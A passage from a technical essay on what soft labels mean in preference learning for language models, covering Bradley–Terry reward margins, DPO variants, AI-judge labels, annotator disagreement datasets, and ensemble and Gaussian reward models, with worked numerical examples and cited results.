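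The choice also changes what counts as a good score. If a statement is true with probability 0.7 and the reference standard is the yes-or-no outcome, the best prediction, 0.7, has an expected squared error of 0.21, as it did for the bridges. If the statement's truth value is itself 0.7, the same prediction has an error of 0. An error of 0.21 can therefore come from a perfect credence, but for degrees of truth it would mean that predictions typically miss by about 0.46. An error of 0 doesn't show that the labels are degrees of truth, because a model that exactly matches the vote shares also gets 0.

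### Accuracy when truth has degrees

Philosophers have worked out what accuracy means when a statement can be something other than true or false. Their work starts from James Joyce's argument that rational credences, or degrees of belief, must obey the laws of probability. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.7 that a bridge opened before 1900 and also 0.7 that it did not. One statement has the truth value 1 and the other 0, so the squared errors add up to 0.09 + 0.49 = 0.58 whichever is true. Credences of 0.5 would give a total of 0.50 in both cases. The original credences are therefore less accurate either way, which Joyce counts as a defect.

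Williams (2012), in *Gradational accuracy and nonclassical semantics*, generalises the argument to truth values other than 1 and 0. On Joyce's assumptions about accuracy, rational credences must be weighted averages of the truth values a statement could have, as Smith's expected truth value is. The laws of probability follow only if every truth value is 1 or 0. For example, if a man is tall to degree 0.7 and the minimum rule holds, a credence of 0.3 in "he is tall and not tall" is exactly right, but the same credence is needlessly inaccurate if contradictions always have the value 0.

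The argument needs the truth values as inputs. Williams (2013), in *Probability and nonclassical logic*, interprets a truth value as the degree of belief that someone who knew everything should have in the statement. Theories disagree about this number for a borderline case:

| Status of "he is tall" | Ideal degree of belief | Squared error of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither true nor false | 0 | 0.49 |
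| Both true and false | 1 | 0.09 |
| Half true | 0.5 | 0.04 |
| True to degree 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |

On the version of supervaluationism that Williams considers, the ideal belief in a borderline statement is 0. If a man is borderline tall, someone who knew everything would completely reject both "he is tall" and "he is not tall", but would be certain that he is one or the other. A model that outputs 0.7 for "he is tall" and 0.3 for "he is not tall" would then have both values too high, even though they sum to 1.

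Other theories provide no number to compare a model's output with. Williams notes that Tim Maudlin, for example, uses a third truth status that gives no guidance for belief. *Towards the Inevitability of Non-classical Probability* (Molinari, 2023) extends a related argument to several non-classical logics, but only where the ideal beliefs are all 0 or 1, which excludes a truth value of 0.7. Developers can use these results to score a model once they have chosen a theory of borderline cases, but the results don't include data that would show which theory to choose.

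The final table sets out what a test can check under each reading, and what a user learns from a model that passes.

| Reading of 0.7 | Reference standard | Can anyone observe it? | What "calibrated at 0.7" tells a user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credence | Settled facts | Yes, if there is a record | About 70% of the statements given 0.7 are true |
| Annotator share, checked on average | Votes of randomly drawn annotators | Yes | Annotators say yes about 70% of the time across these items, but the share for this one may differ |
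| Annotator share, checked item by item | Vote share in a named population | Yes, within sampling error | About 70% of that population would say yes to this item |
| Degree of truth, from a measurement | A curve from height to degree | The height, yes, but someone chooses the curve | The man's height is where that curve gives 0.7 |
| Degree of truth, from sharpenings | Share of a list of cutoffs | Yes, once someone has chosen the list and weights | The man counts as tall on 70% of the listed cutoffs |
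| Credence about a hidden cutoff | Whether the man is really tall | No | Nothing that a test could confirm |

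## Preference labels: a split vote or a slight preference

Reward models are usually trained on pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a preference label for each pair. The label is 1 if response A is better, 0 if response B is better, or a number in between. A label of 0.75 can mean that three-quarters of people prefer A, that a judge is 75% sure A is better, or that A is slightly better. In the last case, the label measures how much better A is. This resembles a degree of truth, but "A is better than B" can be wholly true even if the difference is tiny.

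### From a reward margin to a probability

A reward model gives each response a score, r. The Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, turns the reward margin m = r_A − r_B into the probability that A is preferred:

P(A over B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−m)) = σ(m).

This is the softmax again, with σ as shorthand for the last formula. Training with cross-entropy works as it did for a yes-or-no question, with the margin as the logit. For a label p, the best margin is ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 for a label of 0.5, ln 3 (about 1.1) for 0.75, about 4.6 for 0.99, and infinite for a hard label of 1.

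Under this model, reward margins add. If A beats B and B beats C, each with probability 0.75, the odds multiply to 9 to 1, so A must beat C with probability 0.9. A group's votes need not follow this rule. Suppose one annotator ranks three responses A, B, C, another B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Two of the three annotators then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of rewards can reproduce these shares, and the best fit gives all three responses the same reward.

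### Two pairs of letters

Suppose a user asks an assistant for a note declining a wedding invitation, and four annotators compare two drafts. In one case the drafts are nearly identical, but A ends a little more warmly. All four annotators slightly prefer A and give it 0.75. In another case A is brief and B apologises at length. Three annotators strongly prefer A and give it 1, while the fourth finds it cold and gives it 0. The average is 0.75 in both cases, and since cross-entropy depends only on the average, a reward model learns to score A 1.1 higher than B in both.

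When the developer trains an assistant, the reward model favours the warmer ending and the brief note equally. The warmer ending is slightly better for everybody, while the brief note suits three users in four and badly disappoints the fourth. The assistant would have served that user better by asking what tone they wanted.

The first case produces 0.75 only because the annotators could express a slight preference. If they had to tick A or B, all four would tick A, and the label would be 1. (A forced choice could still give 0.75 if the drafts were so hard to tell apart that each person would tick A three times in four.)

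### "Slightly better" as a share of people

Annotators for Meta's Llama 3 could call a response significantly better, better, slightly better or marginally better than another. Liu and colleagues say the developers merged the top two levels for training and discarded pairs in the other two. They propose keeping every pair and converting the answers to numbers, such as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.

Liu and colleagues assume that the average of these numbers for any pair equals the share of the population that prefers A. For example, when 80% of the population prefers A and annotators can answer only "better", "same" or "worse", the assumption holds if 60% say "better" and 40% say "same", because 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. They call this the wisdom of the crowd, after a contest in which 787 people guessed the weight of an ox. The guesses averaged 1,197 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198.

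To give the levels a numerical meaning, they suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of the population think A is better. This defines the label as a share of annotators, but it also asks annotators to predict other people's preferences instead of reporting their own. Unlike the people at the contest, who could look at the ox, an annotator sees only two drafts and has to imagine the population.

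Errors in these predictions may not cancel out. Suppose 75% of people prefer A. The assumption holds if everyone reports their own choice as 1 or 0, or if everyone knows and reports the true share, because the average is 0.75 in both cases. But it fails if people lean towards their own taste while allowing for others, so that those who prefer A answer "slightly better" (0.75) and those who prefer B answer "slightly worse" (0.25). The average is then 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625.

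The guideline also removes strength of preference from the labels. All four annotators think the warmer ending is better, so if they represent the population, the guideline's correct label is "better", or 1, however small the improvement. All four should label the brief note "slightly better", although none of them thinks it is only slightly better.

Liu and colleagues tested their method with simulated annotators. They treated the probabilities from a large reward model as the population's preferences, drew labels with the correct average, and trained two small reward models on them. On pairs unlike the training data, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model got 76.7% right with two-level labels, 80.2% with three levels, 81.0% with five, and 81.9% with the exact probabilities. On pairs like the training data, accuracy rose only from 93.3% to 93.8%. Finer labels therefore help when the assumption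 is true, but the simulation guaranteed that it was true, so the results don't show whether human annotators would satisfy it.

Another experiment replaced some of the pairs with ties, labelled 0.5. When a quarter of the training pairs were ties, the Llama model's accuracy on unfamiliar pairs barely changed (76.6% to 76.7%), but its cross-entropy against the large model's probabilities fell from 1.04 to 0.33. The ties seem to have reduced the model's overconfidence more than they improved its choices. When all the pairs were ties, accuracy fell below 50%, since a model can fit such data perfectly by giving every response the same reward.

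### How much better

The Bradley–Terry model infers how much better a response is from how often people choose it. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) object in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that almost everyone would choose a response without an obvious spelling mistake over the same response with one, and correct medical advice over dangerous advice. Both labels would be close to 1, although the improvement in medical advice matters far more.

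No training method that uses only comparisons can always find the model a developer would like best. Suppose one model gives the better answer to a medical question and another gives the better answer to a question about style. Two developers agree on which answer is better for both questions, but the first cares more about medicine and the second cares more about style. Their comparisons are identical, so any method that relies only on comparisons picks the same model for both developers, and one of them gets the model they like less.

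Whitfill and Slocum therefore asked five labellers how much they would pay to replace one response with the other in more than 25,000 pairs. This took about 6–10% longer than ordinary comparison. They then used squared error to train models to match the reward margin to the stated amount. In one test, labellers also said which they preferred overall of two models that differed on only three prompts. Training on the amounts favoured the labeller's choice 90% of the time, compared with 83% for training on comparisons.

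A chatbot trained on the amounts labellers said they would pay gave the preferred response about as often as one trained on comparisons (51.6% against 51.1%). When the researchers weighted each pair by those amounts, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%. The chatbot trained on amounts did worse on pairs that differed only in style. That is a sensible trade-off if the amounts are right, but the labellers didn't have to pay them, and the researchers had to rescale each labeller's answers to make them comparable.

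Asking people how much they would pay for the response they prefer distinguishes a slight preference about spelling from a strong one about medicine, but averaging the amounts still hides disagreement. The average is $1 if four people would each pay $1 for the warmer ending, and also if three would pay $2 for the brief note and the fourth would pay $2 to avoid it.

### Direct preference optimization

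Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains an assistant on preference labels without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the usual aim of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is to maximise the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference model. The reference model is normally the assistant before this stage of training, and a larger β keeps the new model closer to it. If π₀(y) is the probability that the reference model writes response y, the best new model writes it with probability

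π(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y) / β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for the reward gives r(y) = β log(π(y) / π₀(y)) + β log Z. The term with Z is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels in the margin:

m = β [log(π(A) / π₀(A)) − log(π(B) / π₀(B))].

The developer can put this margin, m, into the Bradley–Terry model and train the assistant directly. If A is the preferred response, the loss is −log σ(m).

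At β = 1, a margin of 1.1 makes the ratio of A's probability to B's three times what it was in the reference model. At β = 0.1, a common setting, the ratio becomes 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, times as large. That is a change of about 6% per token if it is spread over 200 tokens. So even a perfectly fitted vote share of 0.75 doesn't make the assistant give the majority's preferred answer three-quarters of the time.

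Rafailov and colleagues don't always want an assistant's answers to match the share of people who hold each view. They say a model should know about a misconception that half of people believe, but should not state it as true in half of its answers on the subject.

### Two losses for soft preference labels

Conservative DPO uses ordinary cross-entropy with the preference label p:

L = −p log σ(m) − (1 − p) log σ(−m).

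The push on the margin is p − σ(m), which is zero when the probability implied by the margin equals the label.

Furuta and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels*, propose geometric DPO. They replace the probability of the preferred response with a weighted geometric average, π(A)ᵖ π(B)¹⁻ᵖ, and that of the other response with π(A)¹⁻ᵖ π(B)ᵖ. They do the same for the reference model, and the loss simplifies to

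L = −log σ((2p − 1) m).

The push is now (2p − 1)(1 − σ((2p − 1) m)). At p = 1, both losses equal the ordinary DPO loss. The table shows the push on the margin in other cases, where positive numbers mean a push towards A.

| Label | Current margin | Conservative DPO | Geometric DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 1.1 | 0 | 0.18 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.20 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
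| 0.5 | 1.1 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 3 | −0.45 | 0 |

Training starts at a margin of 0 because the assistant is still identical to the reference model. At that point, the two losses give the margin the same push for any given label, but the pushes differ once the margin moves. With a label of 0.75, conservative DPO stops raising the margin at 1.1 and lowers it if it goes higher. Geometric DPO keeps raising it, but more weakly as the margin grows.

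When a pair's label is 0.5, conservative DPO pulls the margin back to zero, while geometric DPO does not update on the pair. At zero margin, the ratio of the two responses' probabilities is the same as in the reference model. If that model was ten times as likely to write A as B, the ratio returns to ten. Furuta and colleagues call the pull unnecessary because, they say, it forces the two responses to be equally likely, but that holds only if they were equally likely under the reference model.

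Conservative DPO suits a label that the model's implied probability should match, such as a vote share or a credence that A is better. Suppose half the annotators strongly prefer the brief note, half strongly prefer the long apology, and training on other prompts has made the assistant increasingly brief. Conservative DPO counteracts this drift, which half of the annotators would dislike. Geometric DPO suits a label that measures how much a preference matters. If the two drafts are equally good, there is no reason to train the model to restore their original ratio. If A is slightly better for everyone, a gentle push towards A is reasonable however far the margin has already moved.

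The geometric loss can also distinguish the two wedding cases if the developer enters each annotator's label separately. With four labels of 0.75, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows. Labels of 1 and 0 give the ordinary DPO loss, and with three 1s and one 0 the average loss is lowest at a margin of 1.1. But Furuta and colleagues define their soft label as an average over people's votes, which makes the two cases identical again.

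### A better predictor and a worse writer

Furuta and colleagues illustrated the difference with a one-dimensional bandit, an artificial problem in which a model chooses among 100 numbered actions whose rewards follow a straight line. They used the Bradley–Terry model to generate preferences for 500,000 training examples, clustered around actions 20 and 70. They then learned a reward function with each loss and calculated the resulting policy, meaning the probability of each action. Conservative DPO fitted the data accurately, but its most likely action was in a low-reward region. Ordinary and geometric DPO put more probability on high-reward actions.

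An accurate fit can lead to a poor choice. Suppose there are only two possible replies, the reference model writes the dull one 20 times as often as the good one, the true margin in favour of the good reply is 1.1, and β is 1. Fitting the margin exactly changes the odds of the dull reply from 20:1 to 20:3, so it is still more likely. A loss that exaggerates the margin to 4 makes the good reply nearly three times as likely as the dull one. Lowering β to 0.25 would have a similar effect without distorting the margin, so the bandit result depends partly on how closely the policy stays to the data, as well as on what the labels mean.

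The researchers found the same pattern in language models. On Plasma Plan, a set of everyday tasks such as going to see a film, an AI judge compared the trained model's plans with GPT-4's. It preferred the trained model's plans 66% of the time after ordinary DPO, 36% after conservative DPO and 72% after geometric DPO. But conservative DPO was, on average, the best of the three at predicting which of two plans the judge would prefer. On datasets of summaries and conversations, the win rates differed by only a few percentage points.

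Furuta and colleagues argue for soft labels on the grounds that preferences vary from person to person, but the labels in their experiments came from one AI model, PaLM 2-L, which also judged the results. The experiments show that geometric DPO trains models whose outputs PaLM 2-L rates highly. They don't show how the method handles the preferences of a human minority. The paper leaves labels from human votes to future work.

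### When some labels are wrong

Eric Mitchell proposed conservative DPO in 2023 for hard labels that might be mistaken. It replaces every 1 with 1 − ε, where ε is the estimated rate of mistakes. This label smoothing doesn't remove the effect of the mistakes. If 75% of people prefer A and annotators accidentally flip 10% of their votes, the recorded share for A is 0.70. Smoothing with ε = 0.1 lowers the target further, to 0.66.

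Robust DPO corrects the share instead. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the loss as

L = [(1 − ε) L(A over B) − ε L(B over A)] / (1 − 2ε),

where L(A over B) is the ordinary DPO loss with A preferred. At ε = 0.1, a vote for A counts as 1.125 and a vote for B as −0.125, so a recorded share of 0.70 becomes 0.7 × 1.125 − 0.3 × 0.125 = 0.75. The correction only makes sense if the flipped votes really are mistakes. The annotator who found the brief note cold made no mistake, and treating that vote as partly accidental would push the margin higher than the real share justifies.

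Smoothing has had mixed results in recent comparisons. Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, trained three language models on hard preference labels and compared conservative and robust DPO with ordinary DPO on seven benchmarks. Conservative DPO won more than half of the comparisons in only 3 of the 21 combinations of model and benchmark, and robust DPO in 7. But *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) reports a large benefit for a small model trained on machine-made labels. With more smoothing, it beat or tied with a model trained on the original labels 67% of the time, up from 37%. We can't infer much from either result about labels that were soft from the start, because smoothing treats every pair alike.

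Cho and colleagues' own method treats each pair as a mixture of a correct label, a flipped label and a tie, and estimates their weights from the model's current margin. A margin well above the running average suggests that the label is correct, one well below it suggests a flip, and one near it suggests a tie. Training then reinforces the label, reverses it or pulls the margin towards zero, in proportion to those weights. The method won more than half of the comparisons in 19 of the 21 combinations. It separates ties from errors, which a single soft label can't do, but if the model has learned mostly from the majority, the method could classify a sincere minority preference as a flipped label.

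*ADPO* (2025) compared hard and soft labels in 12 scenarios using artificial data. Hard labels did better in 7, particularly with heavy random noise, and soft labels did better in 5, particularly when the test data differed from the training data.

In *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) assume that each soft label may be somewhat wrong. Their method moves the label p by up to √(k p(1 − p)) in whichever direction increases the current loss, so a larger k allows a larger shift. At k = 0.05, a label of 0.75 leads to a margin of about 0.63 instead of 1.1, and a label of 0.55 leads to a margin of 0. The allowed shift is largest at 0.5, which makes sense if a label near 0.5 is an unreliable guess. It makes less sense when a label of 0.55 is a share of ten thousand votes, which is very precise, while a hard label from a single annotator isn't shifted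 at all.

Kim and colleagues list several sources for such labels: averages of human votes, repeated answers from an AI judge, a percentage the judge writes, the judge's token probabilities, and the scores of an existing reward model. Their formula treats all these alike.

### Probabilities from an AI judge

Anthropic's paper *Constitutional AI* (2022) helped to establish the use of AI-generated preference labels. The researchers gave a language model a conversation, two possible responses, and a principle for choosing the less harmful one, picked at random from a set of 16. They took the model's probabilities for the two options, rescaled them to sum to 1, and used them to train a reward model. These soft labels gave much better results than hard labels. The researchers suspected this was because the probabilities were fairly well calibrated, as they had found on test questions with known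 answers. On that explanation, the label is the model's degree of confidence that one response is the right choice.

The probabilities became far less useful when the model reasoned in writing before choosing. Its reasoning usually ended by naming an option, so the probability of that option was close to 1. Limiting the labels to between 0.2 and 0.8 helped slightly, and limiting them to between 0.4 and 0.6 helped more. Without these limits, the trained assistant gave more extreme responses.

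The tighter limits change a label of 0.99 to 0.6 and reduce its target margin from 4.6 to about 0.4. Since nearly all the original probabilities were close to 0 or 1, nearly all the new labels must have been 0.4 or 0.6, which makes them hard labels with heavy smoothing. The researchers chose 0.6 for its effect on training, so it doesn't represent the model's credence or an estimate of how many people would agree.

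Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, used a similar method to compare AI feedback with human feedback. They took a model's probabilities for the tokens "1" and "2" and trained a reward model on these soft labels. Because the order of the responses can influence the model, they asked it once in each order and averaged the probabilities. This removes some bias, but it adds another way to get a label of 0.5. A model that gives 0.9 to whichever response comes first will give A 0.9 in one order and 0.1 in the other. These average to 0.5, the same label as from a model that finds the responses equally good.

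People preferred summaries from the assistant trained on AI feedback to those from a baseline fine-tuned only on example summaries 71% of the time. The figure for human feedback was 73%, and the difference was not statistically significant. So the labels were good enough to train on. Lee and colleagues checked the labels themselves by rounding each one to 0 or 1 and comparing it with a human's choice. The score would be the same if every 0.6 were a 0.95, so this test can't show what the soft values mean.

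*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes AI feedback as replacing the probability that a human prefers A with an AI's estimate of it. If that probability is a share of people, the estimate should match how a population votes. *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested AI judges by this standard, with ten votes on each of 1,000 pairs. For a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters, the mean squared error was 0.116 for its token probabilities and 0.122 for the share of 30 repeated answers, so both typically missed the vote share by about 0.34.

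Training reduced the error. With a fixed budget of 50,000 votes, Li and colleagues compared ten votes on each of 5,000 pairs with one vote on each of 50,000. The single votes worked better when the judge was rewarded with the Brier score, giving a squared error of 0.076 against 0.097. Temperature scaling alone reached 0.084, which means that much of the improvement came from making the judge less overconfident. However, the votes came from another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answering as randomly chosen personas, rather than from people, so the judges learned to predict one model's imitation of a population.

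## Reward models that represent disagreement separately

A single reward margin combines how much better one response is with how much people disagree about it. Several newer reward models have separate outputs for the two. These models are worth building only if annotators disagree for good reasons, because if they were just careless, their votes might as well be averaged.

### Why annotators prefer different responses

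In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied the individual annotations behind two public datasets previously released only with combined labels. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs of responses and said whether the better one was slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators rated both responses in each of 12,000 pairs from 1 to 5, so the response an annotator rated higher counts as preferred. The researchers called a pair diverging if annotators preferred different responses and at least one preference was more than slight. These pairs made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. Annotators on both sides had significant preferences in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

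The researchers developed a list of ten causes from 100 diverging pairs in each dataset. Many pairs had more than one cause, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
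| Refusals on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Two ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

In MultiPref, 86% of the diverging pairs involved no error that the researchers could identify, and in HelpSteer2 the figure was 76%. For example, one user told the assistant to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. In one response, the assistant introduced itself as a server, and in the other it displayed a command prompt. Both are reasonable readings of the request.

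The researchers used their own judgement to identify the causes of disagreement. When three of them labelled 50 more pairs from each dataset, their agreement was only moderate (about 0.6 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

Some split votes also come from people who would not give the same answer twice. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) measured how much each annotator's judgements varied within a theme in the PluriHarms dataset. Most annotators were more consistent than a random baseline, but consistency varied gradually across annotators, with no separate group of bad ones. Removing a few careless people would therefore not ensure that the remaining votes reflect settled preferences.

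### Firm choices on contested pairs

Zhang and colleagues then trained reward models with 8 billion parameters and tested them on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. One model learned to predict the combined HelpSteer2 ratings. The average gap between its scores for the two responses was 1.57 points when annotators agreed on the better response and 0.86 when most of them called it a tie. The gap was 1.22 on diverging pairs and 1.34 on pairs with significant preferences on both sides, which is 85% of the gap on pairs where annotators agreed.

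A small margin is therefore a poor sign of disagreement. The researchers checked this by ranking pairs from the smallest margin to the largest and calculating the chance that a diverging pair came before an agreed one. An ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model scored 0.46 on MultiPref and 0.48 on HelpSteer2, slightly below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

These models had learned from majority labels. Training on every annotator's vote should in theory pull the margins of contested pairs towards zero, but the scores were still 0.44 and 0.49. The extra votes did make the MultiPref model less confident even on agreed pairs, where its average probability for the response it favoured fell from 0.79 to 0.67. Training had apparently adjusted its probabilities for how often people disagree, without teaching it to identify the pairs they disagree about.

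The researchers' alternative predicts the mean and variance of a bell curve of rewards for each response. To imitate an annotator, it draws one reward from each response's curve and takes the difference. A difference of less than 0.5 means a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 means "slightly better", and anything larger means "significantly better". Training matches the predicted frequency of each answer to the annotators' answers. This model scored 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2 at detecting diverging pairs, and it picked the preferred response as often as the Bradley–Terry model did. A third model, which predicted how many annotators would give each rating from 1 to 5, reached 0.65 on HelpSteer2. That is a clear improvement, but the model still ranks an agreed pair as more divisive than a diverging one about a third of the time.

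### Pairwise calibration

Another approach is to train several reward models, each with its own consistent taste. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, give each model j in such an ensemble a weight αⱼ, and the weights sum to 1. For a pair of responses, each model votes for the one it scores higher, however small the difference. The ensemble's share for response A is then

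p̂ = the sum of αⱼ over all models with rⱼ(A) > rⱼ(B).

If p is the share of annotators who prefer A, the ensemble is perfectly calibrated when p̂ = p for every pair. It is ε-calibrated when the average of (p̂ − p)² is at most ε.

In the wedding example, three of four annotators prefer the brief note to the long apology. Four equally weighted reward models match that split if three of them score the brief note higher. If a developer trains a separate assistant on each reward model, one of the four assistants will write long apologies.

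An ensemble can also match votes that a single Bradley–Terry model cannot, such as those of the three annotators whose rankings form a circle. Three equally weighted models, one for each annotator's ranking, match every vote share exactly.

Copying every annotator would take far too many models, but Halpern and colleagues prove that an ensemble needs only on the order of 1/ε models to keep its average squared error within ε. If a developer copies the preferences of k randomly chosen annotators, the expected squared error on a pair is p(1 − p)/k, where p is the share of all annotators who prefer the first response. This is never more than 1/(4k), and some group of k annotators must do at least as well as the average group. With 25 models, the average squared error can therefore be kept to 0.01 or less, a typical error of 0.1, however large the population is.

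A good ensemble can be hard to find even when one exists. The paper proves that finding a *perfectly* calibrated ensemble is NP-hard, even for a single prompt with a finite list of responses and exactly known vote shares. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can solve every such problem in polynomial time. The result doesn't rule out good approximations.

The paper also proves that developers can drop models with extreme preferences without losing too much calibration, but the guarantee is weak where people disagree a lot. A model counts as an outlier only if it disagrees with random annotators more than twice as often as the lowest achievable rate. On MultiPref, even a model that always predicted the majority preference would disagree with 37% of the votes. An outlier would therefore have to disagree with more than 74%, so a model that chose by coin toss, which would disagree with about 50%, would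 not count as one.

### Training an ensemble one model at a time

Halpern and colleagues build each ensemble one model at a time. The first model learns from the vote shares, and each later model learns from the gaps between the vote shares and the ensemble's current output. If the share for A is 0.75 and the first model votes for A, the gap is 0.75 − 1 = −0.25, which pushes the second model towards B. After adding each model, they refit all the weights to minimise the squared error.

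Taken literally, the published formula has a flaw. If everyone prefers A and the ensemble already outputs 1, the gap is 0. The formula then pushes the next model towards whichever of the two comes second in the data, even when that is B. Choosing the weights again should limit the effect.

The researchers tested ensembles of up to eight models on four datasets. Ensembles of two to four models had a lower squared error on new prompts than any single model could achieve, and the gains tapered off at around six models. But this comparison counts a single model's output as one whole vote, so its error on a pair with a majority share of m is at least (1 − m)². A Bradley–Terry model that outputs a probability of 0.75 for a 75% majority would have no error if the comparison used that probability directly.

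The benchmark is also easy to beat when people disagree a lot. Two equally weighted models that disagree on every pair always produce a share of 0.5, with an error of (m − 0.5)². Subtracting the benchmark's error of (1 − m)² leaves m − 0.75, so these useless models beat the benchmark whenever the average majority share is below 75%. The average was 63% for MultiPref and 74% for HelpSteer2, so the results on the other two datasets are better evidence, particularly those on summaries of Reddit posts, where the average was 84%.

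The models in each ensemble ranked responses differently. On the question of whether the Bible is based on facts, the first five models all ranked a cautious, neutral answer highest. These answers differed mainly in tone, emphasis and length, which fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that much of the disagreement concerns style.

### What vote shares cannot show

A perfectly calibrated ensemble may still represent the wrong groups of people. Suppose an assistant can write a short, medium or long note. In one population, half the people rank them short, medium, long, and the other half long, medium, short. In another population, half rank them medium, short, long, and the other half long, short, medium. Every pair of notes gets a 50–50 vote in both populations.

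The compromise is the medium note in the first population and the short note in the second, because each is everybody's second choice. An ensemble of two models could match every vote share in the first population while using the second population's rankings. If the developer then offered the first population each model's favourite, people would see the medium and long notes, and half of them would not find their own favourite. More votes on the same pairs would not distinguish the two populations, but asking people to rank all three notes would. Halpern and colleagues accept this limit of pairwise votes and look for any calibrated ensemble instead of trying to recover the real groups.

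Vote shares also don't show how much each group cares. If three people each gain 1 point from the brief wedding note and a fourth loses 2, the group is better off overall. If the fourth loses 5, the group is worse off, but the vote is still three to one. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves more generally that, with two or more types of user, no method can learn which response has the higher average reward across users without some information about the annotators. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that such information, for example annotators' identities or types, is often missing.

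### A mean and a variance for each response

A Gaussian reward model gives each response a mean reward r and a standard deviation s, which are supposed to represent its quality and the spread of opinion about it. If the rewards for A and B vary independently, the probability that A is preferred is

P(A over B) = Φ((r_A − r_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

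Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, explain why votes alone cannot determine these means and standard deviations. If three responses have means of 2, 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 1, 1 and 2, doubling all six numbers doubles both the top and the bottom of the fraction, so every probability stays the same.

| Pair | Difference in means ÷ combined spread | After doubling | Probability that the first is preferred |
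|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 ÷ 1.41 | 2 ÷ 2.83 | 0.76 |
| A and C | 2 ÷ 2.24 | 4 ÷ 4.47 | 0.81 |
| B and C | 1 ÷ 2.24 | 2 ÷ 4.47 | 0.67 |

A small improvement that people nearly agree on can therefore produce the same votes as a large improvement that divides them. Adding a constant to all the means also leaves the votes unchanged, but this is harmless because only the differences between means matter.

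The unknown scale could even differ between prompts without affecting any vote, because annotators only compare responses to the same prompt. So a standard deviation of 2 for a wedding note and 1 for a medical answer would not show that the wedding note is more divisive.

The model by Zhang and colleagues avoids much of this problem because it uses whether annotators preferred the winner "slightly" or "significantly", as well as which response won. If the difference between two rewards has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, the model predicts a tie 24% of the time. Doubling both the mean and the standard deviation reduces this to 12%, so the annotators' ties help determine the scale. The scale then depends on annotators meaning the same thing by "slightly".

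### Two quality thresholds

Fang and colleagues fix the scale with two thresholds that divide individual responses into bad, middling and good. Suppose the thresholds are at −1 and 1. If z₁ and z₂ are the values of Φ⁻¹ for the shares of people who put a response above the lower and the upper threshold, then

s = 2 / (z₁ − z₂) and r = −1 + s z₁.

If 84% of people put a response above the lower threshold and 16% put it above the upper one, z₁ is 1 and z₂ is −1, so the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. If the shares for a second response are 69% and 31%, the mean is still 0 but the standard deviation is 2, because more people think it is good and more think it is bad. Doubling every mean and standard deviation would now change the predicted shares, so the data can rule it out.

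In a simulation with known means and variances, the method recovered both. The simulated threshold labels came from the same distribution of opinion as the votes, as the mathematics requires. In the experiments on real preference data, the threshold labels came from other models. The researchers scored each response with either the Skywork reward model or a DeepSeek-V4 language model, and set the thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles of the scores.

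A single score doesn't show how much people disagree. If half of readers love a response and half hate it, the judge might still label it "middling" with no sign of the split. Training also uses the human votes, but the labels that fix the scale come from one judge, so the variance learned from them partly measures how hard that judge is to predict. The method allows a developer to collect these labels from people instead.

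The extra labels improved accuracy. For an 8-billion-parameter model trained on MultiPref, accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, was 78.3% without the thresholds and between 80.7% and 83.1% with them. On PPE-P, a test based on human preferences, accuracy rose from 60.9% to at most 61.3%. For models trained on HelpSteer2, the thresholds made little difference on RewardBench (88.2% without them and between 87.6% and 88.8% with them).

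Some of the gain may come from learning from a good judge. The Skywork model scored 93.1% on RewardBench and 66.5% on PPE-P by itself. The main comparison has no Bradley–Terry model trained with the same extra labels, so it doesn't separate the benefit of learning from Skywork from the benefit of representing variance. However, the thresholds weakened the strong correlation between the estimated means and standard deviations, which suggests that the two outputs began to carry different information.

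### Opinions with more than one peak

A Gaussian has only one peak, so it can't represent ratings that cluster around two values. If half of annotators rate a response 0 and half rate it 4, a Gaussian model would have a mean of 2, which would also be its most likely rating, although nobody gave it.

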